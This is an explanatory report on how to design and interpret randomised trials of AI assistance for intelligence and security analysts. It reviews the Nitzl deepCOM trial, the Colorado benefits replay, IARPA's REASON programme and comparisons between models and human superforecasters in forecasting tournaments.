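Suppose that 80 percent of the model group uses the model, 20 percent of the controls use one anyway, and the model group scores 6 points higher on average. Those 6 points are the effect of assignment, or the intention-to-treat effect. A manager can use it to estimate the effect of handing out the tool, including to people who will ignore it. But it understates the model's effect on people who use the model only if they are given it.

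To estimate that second effect, researchers think of the analysts as three types. Twenty percent would use a model whichever group they were in, since that is the share of controls who did. Another 20 percent wouldn't use it even if they had it. The other 60 percent use it only if they are in the model group. Assignment makes no difference to the first two types, so the whole 6 points must come from the third:

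0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × effect = 6

effect = 6 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 10 points

The guidelines call this the complier average causal effect and recommend reporting it after the intention-to-treat effect. The 10-point effect applies only to the 60 percent whose use of the model depended on random assignment. The trial doesn't measure the model's effect on enthusiasts who would have found one even if assigned to the control group.

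The calculation also rests on assumptions beyond the random draw itself:

- Assignment affects scores only through use of the model. This fails if controls lose heart and stop trying, or if the model group also gets a training course.
- Nobody does the opposite of what their assignment suggests, for example by using a model only because the researchers told them not to.
- One analyst's assignment doesn't change another's score.
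- The researchers have measured use correctly. If half the controls who used a model kept quiet about it, the true share is 40 percent and the effect is 6 / 0.4 = 15 points.

Comparing analysts who used the model with those who didn't loses the benefit of random assignment. The users may be the more curious analysts, or the ones who were struggling, and either difference would look like an effect of the model.

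### Updates, uneven skill and artificial tasks

A company can change its model during a trial without telling anyone. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who noticed that a model had begun refusing far more requests, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches the whole model group at once, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some people earlier than others, members of the same group receive different treatments. Researchers can ask the company to freeze the version, or run a model on their own computers, where only they can change it.

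A model's refusals are also part of the treatment. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial with 157 participants, in which half of those with AI had at least one request refused. An analyst who asks about a state's weapons programme might run into the same safeguards, and a trial that used only harmless practice questions would miss their effect.

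Skill with the tools varies a lot, and according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, participants with a model often use it less than researchers expect. Training helps, but if only the model group gets it, the trial measures the combined effect of training and access, as the consultants' trial did. Training everyone before random assignment avoids this, but the trial then measures what the model could do for analysts who have learned to use it, rather than what it does for analysts as they are now. An agency probably wants to know both.

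Researchers may also want to know whether the model helps novices more than experts. According to the guidelines, testing for such a difference requires about four times the sample needed for the main effect. Most trials that report one have therefore found at most weak evidence for it.

A trial's tasks can be too narrow, too hard or too easy. Researchers narrow the work to make a trial manageable, but a finding about one narrow task may not hold for the rest of the job. A trial on the strait might give analysts 20 tidy documents and two hours, while real analysts have thousands of documents, some of them deceptive, and a supervisor who wants changes. In the cyberattack trial, almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI, so researchers could not use those exercises to detect an effect on completion. Similarly, they cannot detect an effect on accuracy with questions that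 every analyst gets right. A small pilot will identify tasks that are too hard or too easy.

Finally, researchers can hide the group assignments from the raters, but analysts always know whether they have the model. Analysts with the model may try harder because they expect it to help, or the control group may try harder to prove they can manage without it.

### How many analysts a trial needs

Sample size depends on three choices. The usual ones are a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the model has no effect, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (called power), and the smallest effect worth detecting, d, in standard deviations of the score. For two equal parallel groups with one score per person,

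number per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the first two choices. With 15 analysts per group, d is √(15.7 / 15), or about one standard deviation. That is an enormous effect, enough to lift an average analyst above 84 percent of unaided colleagues. To detect an effect of 0.3, a trial needs 15.7 / 0.09, or about 175 analysts per group.

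Effects in professional work seem to be relatively small. Nordqvist reports that raters who didn't know which patent lawyers had used AI scored the AI users' drafts 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after 90. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants, enough to detect an effect of about 0.53.

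If a small trial finds a statistically significant effect, its estimate is likely to be too large. If the true effect is 0.3 and each group has 15 analysts, the measured difference has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 percent level. About one trial in eight will reach that threshold by chance, and their estimates will be at least two and a half times the true effect.

Everything that blurs the comparison pushes the numbers up:

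| Design, when the model's true effect is as stated | Effect the trial sees | Analysts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, everyone follows the assignment | 0.30 | 175 |
| 0.3, but only 80% of the model group and 20% of controls use a model | 0.18 | 485 |
| 0.3, with lots drawn for teams of ten (ρ = 0.1) | 0.30 | 333 |
| 0.5, with one rater marking each report on ODNI's scale | 0.30 | 172 |
| 0.5, with three raters per report | 0.39 | 103 |

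For new claims about AI, the guidelines recommend accepting only a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, which raises the required sample from 175 to about 296 people per group. They also state that a trial with 30 people per group has less than a 20 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. That is correct at the 0.5 percent threshold, but at the usual 5 percent threshold the chance is about one in three.

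Few agencies can spare 350 analysts for a trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an account of a pilot study, concludes that researchers should stop pursuing statistical power and instead describe in detail how people work with the model. This is sensible for an office of 15, where a significance test would mostly produce noise, but description can't show whether a judgment would have been different without the model. It would be better to have each of the 15 analysts answer many questions, some with the model and some without. This gives a fairly precise estimate of the model's effect on those 15 people, but a much less certain one for everybody else.

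### Why benchmark scores don't predict the result

A model's score on a benchmark, a fixed test that the model takes alone, doesn't fully measure its effect on people. That effect also depends on what they ask the model, whether they can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and how well they would have done without it. An agency might still prefer to look up a benchmark score because a trial of this size is expensive.

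Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested models from a generation that had beaten experts on biology benchmarks. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks, half with the internet alone and half with language models as well. The researchers trained everyone to use AI before randomly assigning them to groups, and blocked models for the controls, though four controls still reported occasional use. On the main outcome, 5.2 percent of the model group and 6.6 percent of the controls succeeded, a difference that was not significant. With only nine successes in all, the trial could not rule out that the model doubled or halved the success rate. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that success was about 1.4 times as likely with the model, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Judging by the benchmarks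 of the time, one would have expected a much clearer result, though newer models might well do better.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* found that physicians scored higher with the model. Ninety-two physicians worked through five written cases based on real patients, half with GPT-4 and the usual reference sources and half with only those sources. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 35.7 for those without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 6.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with the model took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7, so there was no sign that physicians improved on its answers, although that comparison included only 25 answers from the model alone. Part of the gain may have come from writing more,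 since longer answers scored higher and wrong answers lost no points. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points.

### What a working agency could do

An agency that is about to give everyone a model can run a trial at little extra cost by randomising the order in which offices get it. Most organisations can't install a new system everywhere on the same day, so some offices have to wait anyway. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this an underused opportunity. If the CIA takes two years to put AI co-workers on all its analytic platforms, it could draw lots to decide which offices get them first, and each month compare the offices that have them with those still waiting.

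The waiting offices matter because other things change over two years. Suppose the average mark for reports rises from 60 to 66 in the offices with the model, and from 60 to 64 in the others over the same period, perhaps because of a new training course. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 6 points to the model, but subtracting the 4-point rise in the waiting offices leaves 2. The method fails if managers give the model to the keenest offices first, and the comparison ends once every office has it.

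After that, the agency needs random hold-outs, a small share of questions that analysts answer without the model. If it holds out 10 percent, it needs about 970 questions to detect an effect of 0.3, with 97 of them answered without the model. An even split would need only 350, but analysts would have to work without the model on half their questions. Both figures treat the questions as independent, which is optimistic when one analyst answers many of them. The agency should draw the hold-outs only after a manager has accepted the question, so that analysts can't keep back the ones they want the model for, as the programmers in METR's study did. Urgent warnings can be exempt if someone marks them as urgent before the draw. Hold-outs measure the effect of taking the model away from people who are used to it. If those people's own skills have faded since they started using it, the measured effect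 will be larger than the model's effect when it was introduced.

Replaying old cases puts no live judgment at risk. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, replayed unemployment claims from Colorado. Officials deciding these claims often have to send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer, and the model suggested topics and drafted the questions. Eight officials worked through past claims, alternating weeks with and without the model, and were randomly assigned which came first. The researchers chose this crossover design because the officials differed so much that a trial with parallel groups would have needed too many of them. Nobody received a claim they had handled before. The trial produced 788 drafts, and six reviewers compared drafts for the same claim without knowing where they came from.

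All eight officials said the model was useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per draft, which is indistinguishable from zero, and reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with it. The random controls were essential. Reviewers preferred the model's own drafts to the ones officials had originally sent, by 54 percent to 31, and an agency with only that comparison would probably have bought the system. But reviewers also preferred the drafts officials wrote without the model during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26. Perhaps these eight officials were better than average, took more care because someone was watching, or benefited from having no backlog.

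In Colorado, reviewers preferred the officials' edited versions to the model's raw drafts, but officials with the model did about as well as people without it. In the physicians' trial, people with the model did better than people without it and about as well as the model alone. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this difference.

An intelligence agency could replay old crises in the same way, and it would already know how they ended. But the model's training text may include later news reports that reveal the outcome, and the analysts may know it too. It would be safer to use cases whose outcome never became public, or cases more recent than the model's training text, and to choose analysts who cover other regions.

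An agency can also run the model silently. The model answers each live question at the same time as the analyst, and its answer is stored where nobody working on the report can see it. When events settle the question, the agency can score both answers. This is safe, takes few resources, and shows where the analyst and model disagree. It can't show the model's effect on the analysts' judgments, because they never see its answers. To measure that effect, the agency can release the stored answers for a randomly chosen half of the questions and keep the rest hidden. Because it has the model's answers for both halves, it can check whether judgments change most where the analyst and model started far apart, and whether those changes bring the judgments closer to what happened.

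### Why usage logs mislead

Agencies will have plenty of records of who opened the model, when, and what they did with the output. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats such logs as evidence of correlation only. The main difficulty is that analysts choose when to use the model. In a hypothetical example, they use it mostly on hard questions, where it improves their Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20, but it makes no difference on easy questions.

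| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 10 questions, score 0.05 | 90 questions, score 0.05 |
| Hard questions | 80 questions, score 0.20 | 20 questions, score 0.25 |
| All questions | 0.183 | 0.086 |

The model often improves accuracy and never reduces it, but in the log, analysts who used it appear less than half as accurate as those who didn't. If analysts used it only for easy questions, the log would exaggerate its benefit. Adjusting for difficulty would correct the comparison in this table, but a real agency seldom knows how hard a question was, and analysts may turn to the model for reasons nobody recorded.

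Logs are no better at measuring influence, because heavy use of a model may not change the results. In Colorado, officials used 22 percent of the model's drafts unchanged and discarded only 1 percent. The wording often came from the model, but the trial found no clear change in quality, and officials sent follow-up questions in 87 percent of claims with or without the model. In the laboratory trial, only one task had enough successes to check whether heavier use helped, and the novices who used the models most were not clearly more likely to succeed at it.

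Within a trial, logs supply the 80 percent in the calculation above. The 20 percent is harder to get because the agency's network doesn't record when a control-group analyst consults a chatbot at home.

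## What trials with analysts have found

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test of how a language model changes intelligence analysis. In the half-hour test, 29 German soldiers were randomly assigned to use either an AI tool (14 soldiers) or a keyword search (15 soldiers). The soldiers with the AI tool found many more facts, but the evidence that it improved their judgments is much weaker.

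### Half an hour on a gas attack

In April 2017, sarin gas killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Syria. The American, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped it. Syria, Russia and Iran said an ordinary air strike had hit a rebel store of poison gas. The United States then fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield. In the trial's scenario, it is three days after the attack and a commander wants a written briefing on these events.

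The soldiers were aged 20 to 33 and were studying for a master's degree in intelligence and security at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. They worked from 50 real news articles. About a third were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were unrelated to it. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a search for those words would return every article.

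The tool, deepCOM, has three functions. A language model answers questions in ordinary German and links to the articles it used. It also shortens each article to between a third and a half of its length, mostly by cutting parts of sentences. In earlier versions, the model paraphrased the articles and added information they didn't contain. The third function labels names, places, organisations and times.

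The control group used the same screen with these functions switched off, so they searched by keyword and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Nitzl and colleagues report that military analysts usually have only keyword search on their secure systems, so the comparison was realistic. Analysts who already have a better search engine would probably gain less.

The soldiers spent the first 25 minutes answering 21 questions in a few words each, citing a source for each answer. In the last five minutes they read 19 propositions, rated how likely each was on a five-point scale, and stated whether their confidence was low, medium or high. The answer key came from seven military analysts, with an average of 21.5 years of military service, who had done the same task with keyword search and no time limit.

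### More facts in 25 minutes

The table gives average points for the 21 questions. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| Questions about | With the tool | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where, when and who held the area | 3.57 | 2.47 | 0.002 |
| Evidence for and against a gas release | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.365 |
| Casualties and damage | 3.57 | 2.13 | under 0.001 |
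| Whom each government blamed | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.061 |
| How each side explained the release | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.219 |
| The US air strike | 3.21 | 1.40 | 0.053 |
| Reactions to the strike | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.378 |
| All questions | 18.21 | 11.47 | 0.007 |

Soldiers with the tool scored 59 percent more points overall, a very large difference of about 1.07 standard deviations. The trial was too small to measure the difference precisely, and the published figures give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points. Scores also varied more among the soldiers with the tool (a standard deviation of 7.6 points, against 4.7 for those without it), which may mean that some gained much more from it than others.

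Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps mainly with direct, factual questions, and that the benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. They base this on finding statistically significant gains for questions about casualties and the place and time of the attack, but not for the three sets of questions that needed longer, more argumentative answers. Those sets covered the evidence for a gas release, each side's explanation, and the reactions to the strike.

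The sizes of the gains support this conclusion less well. Soldiers with the tool scored 71 percent higher on each side's explanation and 73 percent higher on the reactions, compared with 45 percent higher on the place and time. But scores on the argumentative questions varied so much from soldier to soldier that groups of 14 and 15 were too small to give a clear result. The gains on the three argumentative sets were between 0.32 and 0.45 standard deviations, about what the patent lawyers gained from their drafting assistant. The tool may have made no difference on these questions or helped as much as AI typically helps professionals.

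Two of the three argumentative sets also came late in the task, when both groups were running out of time. The third set, on the evidence for a gas release, came early, and the tool group scored only 14 percent higher on it, which does fit the paper's explanation. Giving each soldier the questions in a different random order would have separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of time pressure.

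Two of the 21 questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike, and the other asked what pointed to a conventional explosion without poison gas. The right answers were "none" and "nothing", but the AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could answer the question.

Despite these errors, the tool group had the higher average on both trick questions and on every other question except how Germany reacted to the strike. At least some soldiers must have either not asked the tool or not believed it. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many copied its wrong answers, which an agency would need to know before relying on analysts to catch such mistakes.

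### Probabilities and confidence

The second part of the trial is closer to analysts' actual work. For each proposition, Nitzl and colleagues measured how far a soldier's probability rating was from the experts' average, in standard deviations. The tool brought soldiers somewhat closer to the experts, with an average distance of 0.85 compared with 1.04 without it. The reported p-value is 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test they used gives slightly low p-values with small samples, and an ordinary t-test on the published averages gives about 0.06.

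Most of the gain came from two of the six groups of propositions, those about which gas it was (distances of 0.66 with the tool and 1.05 without) and those about what the United States intended by its air strike (0.64 and 1.11). Nitzl and colleagues think the control group did worse on American intentions because it had read less about the strike, which came up at the end of the first part. If so, the tool improved judgments about those intentions by helping soldiers read more of the file.

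The results differed little on the central question of whose account of the attack was correct (0.79 and 0.86). They also showed no clear difference on the trial's only forecasts, of how Syria (1.14 and 1.30) and Russia (0.90 and 0.92) would react. The soldiers had about 16 seconds to judge each proposition and rate their confidence, which is enough for a first impression, but an analyst who had a day to weigh the same evidence might use the tool quite differently.

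Nitzl and colleagues had expected the soldiers with the tool to be more confident, since their work was better, but found no sign of this. The average distance from the experts' confidence ratings was 1.09 with the tool and 1.04 without it (p = 0.639), and both groups were less confident than the experts. The researchers suggest that, because time was short, everyone felt they had missed something.

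This might be good news, because a fluent tool could easily have made the soldiers overconfident. It might also mean they couldn't tell their work had improved. To find out which, researchers would have to compare each soldier's confidence with that soldier's accuracy.

### How far the result carries

The trial covers one incident, and all the soldiers were students. Nitzl and colleagues expect experienced analysts to value such tools even more. It is just as plausible that they would value them less, since an expert on Syria already knows who controlled the town and which newspapers to trust.

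The answer key is more questionable for the probability ratings than for the facts. Nobody disputes that the attack happened in Idlib, but ratings of whose account is correct were scored against the average opinion of seven German military analysts, whose government had publicly taken a side. A soldier whose ratings moved closer to theirs may have reasoned better, or may just have read more of the articles that shaped the analysts' view.

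The researchers could have avoided the problem for the forecasts, one of which was that Russia would go on expanding its air defences in Syria. Several years had passed by the time the soldiers rated that proposition, so the researchers could have checked what Russia did. They scored the ratings against the experts' opinions instead, so the trial doesn't show whether the tool made anyone a better forecaster. Scoring against events would have had its own difficulty, because some soldiers might have remembered what happened.

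One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, though they declared no commercial or financial relationships that could be seen as a conflict of interest. Random assignment limits how far anyone's hopes could affect the result, but someone had to decide how many points each short answer earned, and the article doesn't mention hiding from the markers which group had written it. The soldiers also worked on their own computers at times they chose, so a member of the control group could have looked up a famous attack elsewhere, although the soldiers had to cite an article for every answer.

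Nitzl and colleagues' least convincing claim is that AI can save time. They infer this by comparing the experts' average of 3 hours 49 minutes with the tool group's 30 minutes. But the software stopped both the tool group and the soldiers using keyword search at 30 minutes, so the comparison doesn't show that AI saved time.

On average, the soldiers with the tool rated its potential to speed up analysis 3.9 out of 5. The Colorado officials also liked their model, although it saved them only four seconds per draft. To measure time saved, researchers would have to let both groups work until they finished, or record how long each took to reach the same score.

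The trial also tested all three functions together, so it can't show which of them helped. The soldiers rated the summaries highest, at 4.2 out of 5, followed by the AI search at 3.4 and the name labels at 3.1. Three soldiers stopped using the labels after noticing mistakes, such as people labelled as places.

### Automated reports and a checker for reasoning

Other projects have aimed to automate more of the work. *SmartBook* (2023) describes software that generates situation reports, including a chapter on Russian missile attacks. It reports studies with ten military personnel, who had one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports, and with current and former members of Canadian government boards, who acted as decision-makers. In one evaluation, people judged whether the questions used as section headings were strategically important and would bring out useful tactical information.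 Such ratings measure the software's output, not its effect on an analyst's conclusions.

In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) argue that models are on track to automate strategic analysis. They imagine "CIA analysts in a data-center", a system that combines satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents and answers questions about them. They ran what they call a preliminary uplift study to test these capabilities, but their abstract gives no results. Uplift would be indirect evidence for their argument, since full automation depends on how well the model works alone.

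IARPA planned a more direct test of software to help analysts in its REASON programme. The analyst would write the report, and the software would check its evidence and reasoning, much as a grammar checker checks grammar. As the analyst drafted, the software would suggest evidence they hadn't considered, including evidence against the draft's conclusion, and help them determine which explanation had the strongest support.

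IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) describes the case of "Curveball", whose fabricated account was the source of nearly all US intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants. An official commission found that the intelligence agencies had discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and that signs of the fabrication never reached policymakers. Software that found a contrary report would not have been enough if analysts had then dismissed it. A test of REASON therefore has to measure analysts' conclusions as well as how many useful documents they find.

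IARPA gave the evaluation to an independent team instead of the companies and universities building the software. According to IARPA's *REASON* page, the team was to determine whether the software helps analysts discover valuable evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, and produce better reports. IARPA told bidders that every system had to work with the same software interface so that the evaluators could score it on the programme's metrics.

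This arrangement keeps the software's developers from evaluating their own work. Because the software comments on a draft, evaluators could save the text before and after each suggestion and see exactly what the analyst changed. They would still need a control group, since analysts also revise drafts without suggestions.

IARPA invited proposals in March 2023 and planned nearly four years of work in two phases. It acknowledged at the start that success was not guaranteed. The page for the programme describes the programme's aims and links to documents for bidders, but gives no results.

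### Ten months of questions from security analysts

Like intelligence analysts, analysts who defend computer networks sort through many reports, most of them false alarms, and decide which ones matter. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied 45 of these network analysts at the security company eSentire, in Ireland and Canada. For ten months, the analysts could ask GPT-4 questions as they worked, and the researchers collected the questions.

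*AI helps cybersecurity analysts focus on complex threats, study shows* (Knowles, 2025) reports that the analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4 percent of their questions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that about 31 percent of the questions were about understanding or writing computer commands and 22 percent about writing and editing text. One of the CSIRO researchers concluded that the analysts used the model for support and left "judgement calls to the human expert".

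The questions alone can't establish that. Suppose an analyst asks what a command does, and the model answers that it hides a program from the antivirus software. The analyst then decides that the command is malicious. The log records this as a request for information, although the model's answer practically determined the verdict. If the answer was wrong, the verdict probably was too. The study also had no control group.

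The analysts also asked only 3,090 questions in total, or about 69 each, which is fewer than two a week. Some analysts kept using the model throughout, so the others must have used it even less. Even if the model had changed every judgment it was used for, it would have changed only a small part of these analysts' work. The CSIRO team plans a two-year follow-up that compares the logs with the analysts' own accounts, which should help explain why they used the model. But people can't always tell what changed their minds.

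*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), another study in the same field, examined the reports themselves. Eighteen analysts worked with summaries of 50 real security incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work could take less effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent. All of these benefits can occur without changing what the analysts thought had happened.

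### Training analysts to spot generated images

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a half-hour lesson, rather than a language model, on 32 serving US intelligence analysts. The analysts judged whether each of 40 images was a real photograph or AI-generated. An expert then taught them signs to look for, such as malformed hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows, and they judged 40 more images. The researchers divided the images into two sets and randomly chose which set each analyst saw first.

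They report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72 percent, and that the improvement came from real photographs, where it was 14 points. However, both gains seem to come from a misreading of their own statistical model. The coefficients they publish imply these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Images | Analysts who saw set A first | Analysts who saw set B first | Average |
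|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1 | +10 | +5.5 |
| Real photographs | −4 | +10 | +3 |
| AI-generated | +6 | +10 | +8 |

The two groups gained 10 points and 1 point, so the best estimate of the improvement is the average, about 5.5 points. Averaging cancels out the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images, because one group saw the easier set before the lesson and the other saw it after. The reported 9 points are the gap between the two gains, which mostly reflects how much easier one set was than the other. The improvement was larger for generated images than for real ones.

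Another analysis in the same paper supports this reading. When the results are averaged over the two orders, the analysts became better at telling the images apart (p = 0.003). They also became slightly more inclined to call an image AI-generated, although that shift was not significant. If the improvement had come mainly from real photographs, they should have become less inclined to do so.

Even the 5.5-point improvement may be partly due to practice rather than the lesson. Every analyst received the lesson, so there was no comparison group that judged a second batch of images without it.

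The experiment is still useful for planning a trial of a language model. It took 90 minutes and produced 2,544 judgments from only 32 people, so a crossover trial with serving analysts looks practical.

### Who was tested, and against what

| Who was tested | Comparator | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 German soldiers studying intelligence (Nitzl and colleagues) | The same screen with keyword search | Agreement with seven experts | 18.2 points against 11.5 on the questions; probability ratings slightly closer to the experts'; no clear difference on forecasts |
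| 45 security analysts using GPT-4 (Knowles) | None | What they asked over ten months | 4 percent of questions asked for a verdict; effect on their decisions unknown |
| 18 security analysts, 50 incidents (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*) | Summaries by the model alone | Quality of summaries and effort | Fewer problems when analysts and model worked together |
| 32 US intelligence analysts (Kamali and colleagues) | The same analysts before a lesson | Telling real images from generated ones | 9 points better as reported, about 5.5 when recalculated; no model assistance tested |

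## What forecasting tournaments show about people and models

The German soldiers who tested an AI tool on the Khan Shaykhun file judged only a few forecasts, and the researchers scored those against experts' opinions instead of actual events. In a forecasting tournament, competitors give probabilities for dozens or hundreds of questions with deadlines, such as whether a state will close a strait by March 31. The organisers score each probability once the outcome is known. Over that many questions, luck matters much less than it does in a single report.

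Researchers can use tournaments to make three comparisons. They can compare a model with people to see which forecasts better. They can compare people who have a model with people who don't to measure the model's effect on human forecasts, which is what an intelligence agency most needs to know. They can also compare a combined forecast with the person's and the model's own to see whether the combination beats either one. Most published results compare models with people, and readers can easily mistake them for evidence about the model's effect on people.

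### Volunteers against analysts with secrets

In 2011, IARPA began a tournament in which university teams forecast geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project won. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran the project with thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate ones superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as saying that the project beat its university rivals by 30 to 70 percent, which seems to mean that its Brier scores were that much lower.

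The best-known result comes from a study by Goldstein and colleagues that compared forecasts from intelligence analysts and volunteers. The analysts traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The volunteers, who included ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, stated probabilities, which the project combined using a weighting formula. The volunteers' combined forecasts scored about 35 percent better than the analysts' market, but part of that gap came from the formula. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes as a common misconception the claim, based on this study and relayed by The Washington Times (2014), that the top 1 percent of forecasters were 30 percent more accurate than people with classified information.

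Another remark by Tetlock that AI Impacts quotes suggests how large that part was. He said the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own public market. If so, volunteers trading on public information were roughly as accurate as analysts trading with classified information. That is still uncomfortable for the agencies, but it doesn't show that a typical superforecaster would beat a typical analyst, or that classified information is useless for questions that newspapers have no information about. To find out, IARPA would have had to use the same formula to pool the analysts' stated probabilities.

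IARPA later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which teams combined human and machine forecasts. One entry, SAGE, gave forecasters statistical projections of past trends and beat its human-only baseline. The models behind those projections weren't language models, so they couldn't generate explanations or answer forecasters' questions.

### Models against people

In a 2023 forecasting tournament, GPT-4 did worse than the median forecast of a human crowd and was not significantly better than guessing. By mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, suggested only that the best ones might match an average user of such a site. In 2026, the best AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters.

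ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off political events, so they are closer to intelligence analysts' work. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters still led models on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 in April 2026. On this index, perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50 percent every time scores 50. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in that lead.

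By July, a system from the company Cassi AI had overtaken superforecasters on market questions and was statistically indistinguishable from them overall (p = 0.41), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute had earlier extrapolated, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that models would match superforecasters in November.

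The human half of this comparison is old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same ones. To compare them anyway, the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions it subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the sums:

superforecasters: 0.083 − 0.100 = −0.017

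The Cassi system's adjusted score was −0.022, where lower is better. The 0.005 difference from the human score is tiny, and the human score rests on only 57 market questions. Good Judgment objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the institute is comparing improving machines with a snapshot of superforecasters' performance. The institute had listed the same problem among its caveats and planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

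Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same live questions as the bots during the same season. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus compares the Pros' pooled forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots were less accurate. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

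*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for that last gap, so the Pros' lead could easily be chance. The Pros did better individually than the team scores suggest. Four of them beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine of the ten in the spring.

| Tournament | Questions | Human comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Market and dataset questions | Median of 39 superforecasters, July 2024 | Best system level overall, ahead on market questions |
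| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 99 questions: yes/no, multiple-choice and numerical | Team of ten Pros | Bots behind by 1.25 points (95 percent interval: 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead) |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | Questions shared with the Pros | Team of ten Pros | Bots behind by 0.26 points (p = 0.935) |
| Metaculus Cup, August 2026 | Questions open to people and bots | Human entrants | Bots in five of the top ten places |

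The last row comes from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting bots. A year earlier, he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

Question type may still matter. In the spring, Metaculus found the bots ahead on numerical questions (3.47) but behind on yes/no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), though there were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions. The Pros outscored the bots on 64 percent of all questions, but often by less than the bots outscored them on the rest. A service that needs to avoid occasional large errors would care about that pattern as well as the average.

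An agency could now get machine forecasts on public events that are about as good as those of elite human forecasters. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Far fewer people have studied what analysts would do with those forecasts than have studied the forecasts themselves.

### People with a model against people without

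Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the largest trial, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, on November 21, 2023. They recruited 1,152 people online and kept 991 after excluding those who failed an attention check or didn't use their chatbot. Participants made six numerical forecasts about the end of December, such as the dollar's price in roubles. Each earned $5, with a chance of another $100 for accuracy.

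The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the most capable models, without internet access. The researchers told one of these to reason like a superforecaster, for instance by starting from how often similar events had happened, and the other to ignore such base rates and be overconfident. The control group's chatbot ran on DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, which they told not to forecast.

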